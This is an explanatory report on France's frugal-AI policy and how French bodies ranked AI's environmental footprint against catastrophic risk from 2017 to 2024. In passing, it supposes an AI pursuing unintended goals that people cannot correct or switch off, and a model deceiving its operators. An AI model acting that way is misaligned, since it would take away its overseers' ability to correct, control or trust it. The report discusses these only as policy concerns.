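# Frugal AI and the environmental footprint of AI as a risk priority in France

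## What frugal AI means, and how France came to it before 2023

Frugal AI (*IA frugale*) means using AI only where it is needed and designing it so that its total use of resources goes down. The term comes mostly from French public policy. For close to a decade, French ministries, researchers, senators and campaigners have treated digital technology's consumption of energy, water and materials as one of its serious risks, and they have extended that concern to AI. French officials have been much less concerned about human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, and have tended to call both hypothetical.

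The order is usually reversed in the English-speaking debate on AI safety, the research and policy field concerned with preventing dangerous behaviour and misuse of advanced AI. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention electricity.

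Two countries can agree on most of the facts and still rank these risks differently. The ranking depends on how they compare a measurable harm that is already happening with one that may never happen but would be vastly larger if it did. It also depends on which experts a government already employs, which laws it has passed and what its industry hopes to sell. Some critics go further and make what this report calls the displacement claim, that in France attention to AI's environmental footprint replaced attention to catastrophic risk. Dates matter to this claim because a policy that began in 2017 cannot have been started to avoid warnings issued in 2023, though it could still have drawn attention away from them once they were issued.

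### What each side counts as a risk

The environmental footprint of an AI service is the energy, greenhouse gases, water and materials attributable to it. Training a model, which means adjusting it on large quantities of data, uses electricity, and so does running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Most of this happens in data centres, which may also need water for cooling. Making their servers requires mining and refining metals. Emissions depend heavily on where the electricity comes from, since a kilowatt-hour from a French nuclear plant causes far lower carbon emissions than one from a coal plant.

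Data centres use a smaller share of national electricity than the French debate might suggest. Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, puts it at about 2 to 4 per cent in large economies such as the United States, China and the European Union, and AI accounts for only part of that. But data centres are concentrated in certain places, and they use more than 10 per cent of the electricity in at least five American states and about 20 per cent in Ireland.

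Anyone who ranks the footprint high therefore needs something beyond today's national share, whether the growth rate, the local effects or the climate argument that opens *Pour une sobriété numérique* (2018). In that report the Shift Project, a Paris think tank on the carbon transition, argues that because fossil fuels supply 80 per cent of the world's energy, any growth in total energy consumption makes it harder to get rid of them in time. This argument makes the footprint part of a very large danger, but it is weakened by the fact that AI adds only a small part of that danger.

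Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control. Writers use "existential risk" to mean extinction or irreversible collapse. Catastrophe could result from misuse, as when a group uses a model to help design a pathogen, or from an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend when nobody can correct it or switch it off. The evidence consists of tests of what models can do, incidents, and arguments about how training shapes behaviour. People who rank this risk first often multiply its probability by the number of deaths. A 1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which few other risks can match. Much of the disagreement is about this calculation, because sceptics answer that nobody has measured the 1 per cent and the result is only as reliable as that guess.

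French officials also consider the misuse risks on the list. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review of seven years of national AI policy by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, names cyberattacks and the use of AI to make new nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. It discusses them under "trustworthy AI" and national defence, not as extinction risks.

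### Efficiency, sobriety and frugality

Efficiency means using fewer resources per unit of service, but it does not guarantee lower total use. If each request to a model uses *e* units of energy and people make *N* requests, the total is *E* = *e* × *N*. Suppose the total is 100 units and engineers halve *e*. If *N* stays the same, the total falls to 50. If cheaper and faster answers lead people to make 40 per cent more requests, the total falls only to 70, because the extra requests use 20 of the 50 units saved. If requests triple, the total rises to 150.

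This growth in use, caused by greater efficiency, is the rebound effect. *Intelligence Artificielle, Numérique et Environnement* (Ferreboeuf, 2017) defines it slightly more widely, as a rise in consumption that happens because a technical advance has removed some limit on use, such as price or inconvenience. Hugues Ferreboeuf, an engineer and former telecoms executive who led the Shift Project's work on digital technology, adds that rebound effects have so far outweighed the gains from innovation. That is hard to establish, because total consumption can also rise for reasons unrelated to efficiency, such as population, income or a new product that people want. Only the increase caused by efficiency is rebound. Rising totals do show that efficiency alone has not been enough to reduce consumption, which may be all that policymakers need to know.

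Digital sobriety (*sobriété numérique*) is the French answer to this problem. It means limiting the volume of equipment and use, as well as the resources per unit. The Shift Project's practical version is to buy the least powerful equipment that will do, replace it as rarely as possible and cut superfluous energy-intensive uses. This approach requires people and organisations to ask what a digital service is for.

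Frugal AI applies that demand to AI. For example, if a town hall wants a chatbot to tell residents when the swimming pool opens, using the smallest possible model would be efficient, but frugality requires checking first whether a notice on the website would be enough.

French usage is looser than this. In its glossary, the Cour des comptes treats "frugal" and "sober" AI as synonyms and defines both as an approach that seeks to minimise the environmental footprint of models while keeping performance high. Its example is distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a large one. This definition describes efficiency, because it leaves out the question of whether AI is needed. An official French claim of progress on frugality could therefore be using either meaning.

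The same documents contain a second ambiguity, between AI that consumes little itself and AI that helps others consume less, for example by forecasting a building's heating demand. CESE (2024), France's constitutional advisory assembly of employers, unions and associations, addresses both together and holds that AI multiplies the environmental opportunities of digital technology as well as its risks.

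Analysts add up the footprint using life-cycle analysis, which covers impacts from the mining of materials through manufacture and use to disposal. The result depends a great deal on which stages they include, and more so in France than elsewhere because French electricity is low in carbon. Running a server there emits relatively little, so its manufacture, often in Asia, makes up a larger share of the total. Measuring only the electricity used in operation would miss much of the footprint.

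### The French bodies

AFNOR, ADEME and Arcep all date from the last century. AFNOR, the national standards association, publishes formal standards and lighter voluntary documents, including the frugal-AI specification of June 2024. ADEME, the ecological transition agency, funds environmental projects and maintains the emissions data that French organisations use in their carbon accounts. Arcep regulates telecoms and in recent years has also gathered environmental data on the sector.

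Ecolab, the ecology ministry's innovation laboratory, is younger, and is the closest thing France has to an office for frugal AI. According to *Webinaire ORTM* (2025), a set of Ecolab slides about its own work, it supports green-technology start-ups, looks after the ministry's data, algorithms and source code, and steers public policy on "AI and ecological transition".

### Digital sobriety comes first

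State engineers in France estimated the energy consumption of digital technology as early as 2008. By 2015 there was a wider movement. Transitions²'s *L'agenda pour un futur numérique et écologique* (2019) came out of a programme that started four years earlier and drew nearly 800 contributors, including established organisations such as ADEME, the bank BNP Paribas and the public investor Caisse des dépôts.

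The Shift Project supplied the numbers. According to its *Déployer la sobriété numérique* (2020), it asked Ferreboeuf in April 2017 to set up a working group. The group, which included researchers from Inria and the CNRS (the national research council), reviewed close to 170 studies and had financial support from Caisse des dépôts and the French development agency. It covered networks, data centres, phones, computers, televisions and connected sensors, and counted the energy used to make them as well as to run them.

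In its October 2018 report, the group said that the digital sector's energy consumption was growing by 9 per cent a year and that its share of world greenhouse gas emissions had risen from 2.5 to 3.7 per cent since 2013. Each euro spent on digital technology caused 37 per cent more direct energy consumption than in 2010. The group mainly blamed video, along with the growing number of devices that their owners soon replace. AI does not appear in the report's summary for decision-makers.

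The group based its projections on a 2015 model by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, which used real data only up to 2013. It updated the model to 2017 and added its own scenarios. In the "Sobriety" scenario, growth in the sector's energy consumption falls to 1.5 per cent a year. Despite the name, data passing through data centres still grows by 17 per cent a year and mobile traffic by 24 per cent, while annual production of smartphones and televisions stays at its 2017 level. The Shift Project conceded that this would only prevent an explosion of the footprint, and that shrinking it would take more.

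A year earlier, in September 2017, the government had asked Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician and member of the National Assembly, to prepare a national strategy for AI. His team heard Ferreboeuf on 12 October. Ferreboeuf devoted one paragraph of his written note to AI, arguing that it reinforces existing trends because it means more data to store and move, more computing power and more pressure to replace equipment. He thought moving computation out of large data centres and closer to users might slow the growth of centralised data but would speed up the turnover of devices. He also warned that, by his figures, accessible reserves of indium would last 15 years, and that some of the metals in electronics are also used in wind turbines and solar panels.

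Some of the forecasts in that note now look too high. Ferreboeuf told the mission that digital technology could use 20 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030 in a moderate scenario and 50 per cent in a pessimistic one. A year later the Shift Project itself wrote that the world had avoided Andrae and Edler's worst case but was well above their central one. Inria's figure of 2 to 4 per cent covers only data centres, not networks and devices, so it is not directly comparable with Ferreboeuf's, but it makes his pessimistic scenario look remote. The sense of urgency in 2017 and 2018 depended partly on such forecasts, but the argument about rebound does not.

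### The Villani report and what became of it

*For a Meaningful AI*, published by Villani and his colleagues in March 2018, has a whole part on ecology, titled *Using Artificial Intelligence to Help Create a More Ecological Economy*. The next part, on ethics, covers decisions nobody can explain, discrimination and the auditing of algorithms.

The ecological part opens with two forecasts from the American semiconductor industry: by 2040, demand for data storage would exceed the world's available production of silicon, and computation would need more energy than the world produces. Neither can literally happen, since consumption can't exceed supply. They are extrapolations, and they show that growth in demand must slow at some point, through better technology or restraint.

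Villani's team called for some restraint, arguing that a truly ambitious policy had to go beyond rhetoric about using resources efficiently and look for "more frugal models for technology and economics". The word *frugal* therefore appeared in an official French AI report five years before the extinction statement, and it already meant more than efficiency. The team also noted that France had no clear policy for evaluating the environmental impact of digital products, and suggested a platform to measure it, possibly under ADEME.

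Villani's team also saw a commercial opportunity, believing that France could become the champion of sustainable and ecological AI thanks to its research in nanotechnology and its data on energy, farming, water and transport. The official summary, *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), argues more broadly that France and Europe would not necessarily win their place through a "European Google" and had to invent a model of their own. Ecology was one way to differ from the United States and China. The environmental framing of AI in France was therefore also a bet on competitiveness from the beginning, which makes it hard to treat environmental concern and economic ambition as simply opposed.

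The government took up only parts of the report. The national strategy that President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2018 had four main strands, according to the Cour des comptes: research and higher education, open data, support for priority economic sectors, and ethics. Ecology was not among them, and it has no heading in the court's reconstruction of the budget for the first phase, which ran from 2018 to 2022. The state committed just under €1.3 billion, with 46 per cent going to research, 27 per cent to defence and security, and the rest to public administration and the economy.

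The Cour des comptes found that about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely unimplemented in 2025. It sorted the recommendations into six groups, one of them for ecological issues.

The first phase does include one project with an ecological side. The public supercomputer Jean Zay, in service near Paris since 2019, passes its waste heat to neighbouring buildings. It consumes 19 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year and supplies 4 gigawatt-hours as heat, enough for 1,000 homes according to one passage of the court's report and 1,500 according to another. This is good engineering, and purely an efficiency measure. Its operators more than doubled the machine's computing power between 2019 and 2022, and demand still exceeded capacity at each extension.

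### The Senate's inquiry and the law of 2021

While the AI strategy left out ecology, Parliament examined the environmental footprint of digital technology as a whole. In June 2020 the Senate's committee on regional planning and sustainable development published the results of a fact-finding inquiry. It estimated that digital technology accounted for 2 per cent of France's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, and that without new measures the share could approach 7 per cent by 2040. Phones, computers, televisions and other devices caused about four-fifths of the impact, mostly through their manufacture. The same year, the government's advisory council on digital affairs drew up the *Feuille de route sur l'environnement et le numérique*, which listed 50 measures to make the digital sector "sober" and have it serve the ecological transition.

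The senators behind the inquiry, Patrick Chaize, Guillaume Chevrollier and Jean-Michel Houllegatte, turned its proposals into a bill. It became the law of 15 November 2021 on reducing the environmental footprint of digital technology in France. Its main requirements were these:

- schools must teach pupils about the environmental impact of digital tools and about digital sobriety, and engineering courses must cover the ecological design of digital services;
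- ADEME and Arcep must host an observatory of the environmental impacts of digital technology;
- the regulators must draw up a general framework of criteria for designing digital services sustainably;
- data centres that want a reduced rate of electricity tax must meet conditions on waste heat and water;
- telecoms operators must publish indicators of their environmental commitments;
- municipalities and groupings of more than 50,000 inhabitants must adopt a "responsible digital" strategy by 2025.

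The law relies on information, teaching and tax incentives, and does not cap anyone's consumption. The design framework sets out good practice, but companies do not have to follow it. Still, by the end of 2021 digital sobriety had a place in French statute, and two public agencies had a standing duty to measure the footprint. No comparable French law or agency dealt with loss of control over AI. When generative AI arrived a year later, officials who wanted to examine its electricity use had a method, a budget line and colleagues to consult, while those who wanted to examine extinction risk had none of these. This gave the environmental frame an advantage that did not depend on any judgement about which risk was greater.

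### Frugal AI enters the national strategy

In November 2021, the same month as the law, the government announced the second phase of its AI strategy. The three key objectives were research and higher education, the spread of AI through the economy, and AI that was "embedded, sober and trustworthy" (embedded AI runs inside devices such as cars or robots). This made ecology a formal aim of the strategy a year before ChatGPT was released.

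The Cour des comptes gives partly industrial reasons for the choice. It says that embedded AI suited French transport manufacturers, and that frugality and trust reflected European social choices but were also meant to make French models more competitive and help them spread.

According to its slides, Ecolab built its position on sustainable AI in the same period, from 2021 to 2023, by testing uses of AI for the ecological transition, gathering a community of public bodies and companies, and encouraging research on frugal hardware and software. Ecolab set out these dates afterwards and has an interest in appearing early, but the strategy of November 2021 supports them. The local projects on the slides include cutting the energy use of buildings in Bordeaux and Greater Paris, bringing greenery back into Lyon, and predicting faults in a rural water network. Most of these projects use AI to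 help the environment, which is a separate matter from how much the AI itself consumes.

The funding was limited and came late. The government had spoken of €1.5 billion in state funding for the second phase but eventually programmed €1,055 million, of which €221 million went to the strand for embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI. The Cour des comptes breaks down the €221 million as follows.

| Scheme | Programmed (€m) | Committed by 30 June 2025 (€m) | Paid by 30 June 2025 (€m) |
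|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded AI call for projects | 65.6 | 65.6 | 18.3 |
| European microelectronics project | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Evaluation and security of models | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research infrastructure for decentralised computing | 24.9 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| Frugal-AI demonstrators for local authorities | 18.7 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepGreen, a software platform for embedded AI | 18.4 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
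| Sector testing facilities | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

The only funding line with frugality in its name makes up less than 2 per cent of the second phase. Ecolab also points to two frugal AI projects in the national research programme, of €5.5 million and €5.2 million, which bring the share to just under 3 per cent. The court nonetheless calls French progress on frugality significant, citing small language models, AFNOR's work and a dozen local authorities that had signed up to the demonstrators. In April 2023 it had recommended a charter and a catalogue of good practices for defining and tracking the environmental impact of AI research. It now considers that recommendation carried out because the second phase added an environmental assessment to every scheme, though it wants the impact tracked better.

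France had the vocabulary, the law, the agencies and the formal objective in place before the warnings, but it had not yet committed money to the demonstrators. The court dates their first announcement to June 2023 and the first commitment of funds to July, some weeks after the extinction statement.

The budget line for evaluating the security of models, by contrast, appeared only in January 2025, with the creation of Inesia, a national institute that brings together existing public laboratories and agencies to evaluate AI. The line's budget was nearly twice that of the frugal AI demonstrators, but by the end of June 2025 the government had not chosen a body to manage the money and had spent none of it.

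## How the French AI Commission weighed extinction and the environment, 2023 to 2024

The French government set up its Artificial Intelligence Commission in September 2023, six months after the first of two public warnings about advanced AI. The 15 members had to propose how France should respond to generative AI, and they also had to take some position on human extinction. They set out their views in *AI: Our Ambition for France*, which they handed to President Macron in March 2024.

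### The warnings of 2023

The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Signatories of the extinction statement in May, who also included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, agreed only that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The statement proposed no specific measure, so the laboratory heads among them could sign it and carry on building AI.

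In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including France, the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether intended or not. France agreed to host a later summit.

The Commission said that arguments based on existential risk prevailed at Bletchley, while France promoted a view that recognised AI's risks but also emphasised its benefits. The Commission thought this position could help countries converge, and that France might serve as a "point of equilibrium" while the United States and China competed.

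### Who sat on the Commission

Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot co-chaired the Commission. Aghion is an economist of innovation who won the Nobel prize in 2025. Bouverot chaired the board of the École normale supérieure and was later Macron's envoy for the Paris summit. The members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had publicly dismissed fears of extinction; Arthur Mensch, head of the French model developer Mistral AI; and Cédric O, a former digital minister.

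The Commission groups its expertise into five areas: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international affairs. Neither the environment nor AI safety is one of them. Members met weekly, heard about 600 experts and stakeholders, and consulted some 7,000 people through a government app. They gave the text their "general approval" as a majority consensus, so it doesn't necessarily reflect each member's view on extinction.

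### "Should we be afraid of AI?"

The Commission heads a three-page chapter with this question and answers no, adding that AI needs watching like any other tool. It acknowledges that many people felt otherwise, citing an Ipsos survey for the insurer AXA in which 68 per cent of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development, as did 74 per cent of Americans and 79 per cent of Chinese.

To put these fears in proportion, the Commission compares them to early fears about railways. People wrongly worried that the speed of trains would blind passengers, but they also thought tunnels were dangerous, and the authorities did have to deal with accidents. The Commission concludes that governments should respond to real risks without giving up the benefits. This is sensible advice for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but it is much less helpful for extinction, because nobody would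 be left to improve the regulations.

The Commission then divides the risks of AI into three groups. Risks of imperfection include false answers and biased decisions, and risks of malicious use include cyberattacks and disinformation. Systemic risks affect society as a whole, for example when a few companies control the most advanced systems. A diagram of nearly twenty risks includes "electricity consumption and greenhouse gas emissions" and "critical emergent behavior", which is the closest entry to an AI that escapes control.

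The Commission discusses extinction in a few sentences. It writes that no AI can yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threaten humanity's existence. It calls such prospects hypothetical, says they may never materialise, and concludes that they "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". But it also asks for vigilance, saying that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks, and must have the institutions to respond.

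This is a reasonable statement of priorities, since a government can take a risk seriously without organising its whole AI policy around it. The Commission's argument for it is weaker. In its summary, the Commission rejects "horror scenarios" on the grounds that *today's* AI systems will not end humanity, but the signatories of the extinction statement were concerned about later systems. To answer them, the Commission needed to explain why those systems were unlikely to be dangerous, or how people would keep control of them, and its chapter on fear does neither.

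The gap is more obvious in a later chapter, "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?", where the Commission answers yes. It expects machines to overtake humans in more and more areas, though it is unsure how long this will take, and thinks AI will probably be helping people continuously in every task by 2030. It says progress will very likely be gradual, with no sudden moment when machines become superior.

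Gradual progress would help, because developers could find and correct faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones. It would not guarantee that the methods used to control the weaker systems still worked on the stronger ones, which is the problem that worries AI safety researchers most. The Commission describes a possible dystopia in which AI manipulates opinion, weakens democracy and displaces workers, while a few companies absorb most of the economy's value. In all of these cases people, though perhaps the wrong ones, still control the machines.

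### Weapons, open models and evaluation

The Commission says more about misuse. It writes that generative AI does not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search does, citing *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation. They asked some teams to plan a biological attack with the help of a language model and others with the internet alone, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

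That was good evidence about biological attacks and 2023 models, but it did not cover chemical weapons and could not show what later models would do. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help people without expertise.

The Commission supports open models, accepting that malicious people can obtain them but arguing that openness also helps others build countermeasures and lets more people inspect and improve the systems. Both points are true, but the balance is harder to strike for a model that could help someone cause mass death, because its developer can't recall it once others have downloaded it. The Commission doesn't discuss this case when it sets out the arguments.

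The Commission repeats its request for vigilance in Recommendation 24, which calls for public and private bodies able to evaluate AI systems "as close as possible to usage". Its examples of faults to look for are discriminatory results, leaks of confidential information, child sexual abuse material and threats to users. In adversarial testing, independent teams try to make a system misbehave. The Commission describes this method as very promising but notes that there was no agreement on what a thorough test should include.

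The Commission opposes putting a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", in charge of applying the European Union's AI Act. It argues that AI will be used in every sector, so the regulators of medicine, finance and other fields all need to become competent in it, with shared technical support. Relying on sector regulators makes sense for a scanner or a recruitment tool. But assessing whether a general-purpose model could deceive its operators belongs to no particular sector, and the chapter does not assign that job to anyone. In section 1.2 the Commission had asked for the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems, but Recommendation 24 reduces this mostly to checking products.

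### "Does AI pose a threat to the planet?"

The Commission gives AI's environmental footprint a two-page chapter and its own recommendation. It says AI's effect on the environment depends on how people use it. Using models increases energy consumption, and better efficiency offsets part of the increase, but AI can also speed up green innovation.

The environment chapter is more concrete than anything the Commission writes about extinction, with eight notes citing studies and data. It attributes 20 to 30 per cent of a model's life-cycle carbon footprint to making and transporting equipment, 50 to 60 per cent to developing and using the model, and 10 to 20 per cent to waste. It also notes that public attention had focused on training. For a service like ChatGPT, which then had more than 10 million daily users, answering requests takes more energy in total than training after a few weeks.

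Its main forecast is that AI could consume 85 to 134 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2027, about as much as Argentina or Sweden. The figures come from Alex de Vries's *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), and the Commission warns that they rest on an indirect method. De Vries assumed that the chip designer Nvidia would sell 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027. A server drew between 6.5 and 10.2 kilowatts, depending on the model, and he assumed that all of them would run at full power for the 8,760 hours in a year:

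- 1.5 million × 6.5 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 85 TWh
- 1.5 million × 10.2 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 134 TWh

The calculation overstates consumption by assuming that servers run at full power all the time, and understates it by leaving out cooling and every server sold in earlier years. Later estimates are higher. In May 2025 de Vries calculated that AI hardware could draw 23 gigawatts by the end of that year, or about 200 TWh over twelve months. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 TWh in 2024 and would use about 945 TWh in 2030.

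The Commission expected costs to keep consumption down. A Google search with AI took ten times as much energy as an ordinary one in 2023, and the Commission found it hard to imagine Google offering such searches to its 5 billion users. Two months after the report came out, Google began adding AI answers to its search results in the United States, and by July 2025 they had 2 billion monthly users worldwide, by Google's count. The Commission was right that companies had a strong reason to make each answer cheaper, but cheaper answers also let companies supply far more of them, as the rebound effect would predict.

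The commission's figures on materials were also reassuring. AI processors made up less than 1 per cent of the most advanced chips produced in 2022, and less than 0.00026 per cent of all chips. But counting chips is a poor way to measure their impact, because the total includes tiny, simple components that need far less energy and material than a large AI processor. The figures also don't show how fast the number of AI processors was growing.

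### AI as a green technology

The case for AI's environmental benefits rests on an idea from Aghion's field. Companies that have invented polluting technologies tend to keep inventing them because their staff, knowledge and factories are suited to it. AI could make it easier for these companies to switch to clean technologies. The Commission cites a London School of Economics working paper by Andres, Dugoua and Dumas (2022) that found such an effect in patent data. The Commission also expects AI to reduce emissions by optimising energy, transport, farming and housing.

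Patents, however, record inventions rather than avoided carbon emissions. The Commission says that the impact "must be weighed up against its potential benefits", but the chapter gives no estimate of the total saving to compare with the 85 to 134 TWh.

Recommendation 5 would make France "an AI pioneer for the planet" through environmental transparency, research into low-impact models, and the use of AI for the ecological transition. It emphasizes efficiency and AI as a green tool. Better information might lead some users to choose a smaller model, but frugality in the full sense also means considering whether AI is needed at all, which the recommendation does not cover. The Commission names the ministries of Europe and research to lead the work rather than the ecology ministry, even though Ecolab was already working on the subject there.

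The Commission had a commercial reason for including the environment. It advises France to develop its own advantages rather than chase every advance made elsewhere, and it suggests AI that uses less energy as one of them. In 2018, Villani's team had also proposed this as an advantage for France. Extinction risk had no comparable place in the plan because the Commission did not treat safety research on advanced systems as something French companies might sell.

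### The risk of economic decline

The Commission did not explicitly rank these dangers, but its emphasis and budget both suggest that it put economic decline first. In a section of its summary on the "worrying weakness" of France and Europe, it warned that both risked rapid economic decline if the American lead continued. It said France could end up with few AI companies, while its existing firms could lose ground to competitors that used AI better. It noted that wealth per head had grown by 29 per cent in the United States between 2001 and 2022 but only 14 per cent in France, and that Americans were investing 20 times as much in AI, or three to four times as much when adjusted for the size of the economy.

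The Commission calculated that AI could temporarily double France's annual growth rate and add €250 billion to €420 billion to GDP after ten years. It proposed about €5 billion a year in public investment to achieve these gains.

| | Extinction and loss of control | Environmental footprint | Economic decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main treatment | A few sentences in a three-page chapter on fear of AI; a two-page chapter on AI smarter than humans | A two-page chapter | A section of the summary; a seven-page chapter on prosperity |
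| Evidence | No estimate of the risk | Studies of energy, chips and patents, with a forecast for 2027 | Comparisons of growth, investment and company size |
| Closest recommendations | Evaluation of AI systems in general | Transparency, low-impact models, AI for the ecological transition | Semiconductors, investment in companies, wider business use |
| Cost over five years | €15 million | €100 million | €7.7 billion, €3.6 billion and €2.6 billion |

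The environmental measure accounts for about 0.4 per cent of the €27 billion plan, and evaluation for less than 0.1 per cent. Safety would receive more than the environment if safety spending also included all of the €300 million the Commission budgeted for a diplomatic initiative to create a World AI Organization. This body would set binding standards and assess scientific knowledge about AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It could deal with catastrophic risk, but the Commission describes its purpose much more broadly and gives AI for the environmental transition as an example of a project it might support.

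The economic plan also conflicted with concerns about the environment and extinction. The Commission wanted France to attract private computing centres by simplifying procedures and helping with their electricity connections, which would increase the country's own electricity consumption. The pause letter had criticised an out-of-control race between laboratories, but the Commission called its strategy "a race against time" and wanted France to run faster. It warned that France risked losing control of its future to the countries and companies that mastered AI, rather than to AI itself.

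### The counter-report

Volunteers led by Maxime Fournes of Pause IA, a French group that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, wrote a counter-report accusing the Commission of confusing the two open letters of 2023. The Commission's text shows that they were right. It describes a declaration that put the risk of extinction on a par with pandemics and nuclear conflict, which is the statement of May 2023, but its note cites the pause letter of March. It attributes the declaration to 60 signatories, although more than 350 people had signed the May statement when it came out. It also refers to extinction caused by "out-of-control" AI, whereas the statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction and so could also cover misuse.

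The wrong footnote matters because the two texts contain different requests. Many people who accept that AI could cause extinction still oppose a pause, because they think it unenforceable or expect less careful developers to take the lead. A reader who confuses the two texts could easily suppose that the case against a pause also refutes the warning about extinction. The error also suggests that the Commission had not looked closely at the best-known statement of the view it was rejecting.

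Fournes and his colleagues were opponents with a cause to promote, so their critique is not an independent review. They were also volunteers, without an official mandate like the Commission's. These limits matter more for their judgements about how likely a catastrophe is than for a charge that anyone can check against the text.

They also found the Commission's treatment of the environmental impact superficial. This counts against the displacement claim, at least for this report. If concern about the footprint had crowded out concern about extinction, the Commission should have examined the footprint thoroughly, and even campaigners worried mainly about extinction did not think it had done so.

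The Commission's chairs, Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, largely accepted that their report should have covered the environment better. Two weeks after it came out, they appeared before members of Parliament at a hearing recorded in *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024) by OPECST, the joint office of deputies and senators that advises the French Parliament on science and technology. Senator Ghislaine Senée asked whether the Commission's plans were compatible with limits on energy, water, silica and rare earths. Bouverot replied that the Commission regretted not having been able to deal with the issue better, and called it a major subject on which little data was available. Aghion added that AI and the environment probably needed a report of their own.

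Nobody at the hearing raised human extinction. Bouverot named societal and environmental risks as the ones to bring under control early, and the office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, hoped that better knowledge of AI would leave less room for science fiction. The "great risk" Aghion described was that France might miss out on AI and lose influence in the world. The environment was not a top priority either. Bouverot singled out seven of the 25 recommendations as especially important, and Recommendation 5 was not among them. She brought up the environment afterwards, as a way for France to stand out.

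Other organisations also responded, including the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety group, and UGICT-CGT, which represents managers, engineers and technicians in the CGT union. The CFDT, a rival union that had taken part in the Commission's work, was pleased with the outcome. It saw workplace risks as the ones that needed managing. In *Faire des travailleurs les acteurs de transformations numériques justes et responsables*, Luc Mathieu, a national secretary of the CFDT, welcomed the recommendations on training and on negotiating the use of AI at work (Mathieu, 2024). He wanted workers to test AI tools and help choose them.

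### Parliament's own report

OPECST was already preparing a wider study, which the leaders of both houses had requested in July 2023. Patrick Chaize, a senator behind the 2021 law on the footprint of digital technology, was one of the study's rapporteurs. OPECST presented the study, the Sénat's *ChatGPT, et après ?*, in late November 2024.

In the summary, OPECST says that AI feeds "irrational" anxieties as much as excessive expectations. It calls AI an increasingly political matter that needs democratic control, and finds that its use is still fairly limited and its outlines reasonably well known to specialists. The Commission had similarly advised against both pessimism and optimism. These moderate-sounding positions still need evidence, as any midpoint between two opinions does. The word "irrational" also covers concerns that call for different answers, such as a belief that ChatGPT is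 secretly conscious and a worry about losing control of much more capable systems.

Pierre Henriet, the office's first vice-president, was less confident that anyone knew where the technology was heading. According to OPECST's record of the meeting on the report's adoption, he said that a new technological revolution had taken place in the six years since Villani's report and that another might come in the next six. That is a good reason to pay attention to risks that do not exist yet. Still, the opening speaker at a later OPECST hearing on AI, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, singled out two negative effects, the threat to jobs and the damage to the environment.

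## The AFNOR frugal-AI specification of June 2024

In January 2024, while the AI Commission was writing its report, the ecology ministry's innovation laboratory, Ecolab, started a working group on AI's environmental footprint. AFNOR published the group's document that June as the *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, also known as AFNOR SPEC 2314. It contains a definition of frugal AI, a method for measuring the footprint and 31 good practices. The document is more demanding than the Commission's requests for transparency and low-impact models, because the working group started with whether an organisation needs AI at all.

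### Who wrote it, and why it binds nobody

More than 100 people contributed to the specification, in a group run by Juliette Fropier of Ecolab. The contributors included staff of ADEME and Arcep, computer scientists from the research network EcoInfo, members of the Shift Project, and engineers from companies such as Orange, Thales and Capgemini. The postal group La Poste paid part of the cost. Of the 60 organisations that drew up the good practices, 47 were private, seven public and six academic. The acknowledgements list nobody from Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, although companies like these hold much of the data that the method requires.

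According to Ecolab's web page *Digital ecological footprint*, the project's main aim was to equip French organisations to develop and use frugal AI. The group also hoped to influence future European and international standards and to give public buyers a basis for environmental criteria in their contracts.

A SPEC is lighter than a standard. AFNOR organises the work, but only the members of the working group have to agree on the text. Nobody may present it as a French standard or as equivalent to one. It has no legal force, and AFNOR leaves responsibility for the contents with the authors. Even a full standard is voluntary in France unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. The specification could become binding mainly through buyers writing parts of it into their contracts.

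### What makes a service frugal

The working group distinguishes efficiency from frugality more sharply than the Cour des comptes later did. It defines efficiency as reaching a fixed result with fewer resources, and frugality as starting from a limit on resources and accepting a result that is good enough, with the organisation changing its requirements if necessary. Ecolab's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), the official English summary, describes frugality as reducing the overall need for materials and energy by "redefining usage or performance requirements".

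A service counts as frugal if it meets three conditions:

- somebody has demonstrated that it needs an AI system, rather than another solution that consumes less and achieves the same objective;
- the producer, the supplier and the customer have adopted good practices to reduce its impact;
- the people responsible have questioned the uses and needs beforehand, and these aim to stay within planetary limits.

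These conditions apply to a service rather than a model. Engineers can make a model efficient, but whether a service is frugal also depends on what people use it for and how often. Requiring a demonstration puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use AI, which reverses the usual order in a technology project.

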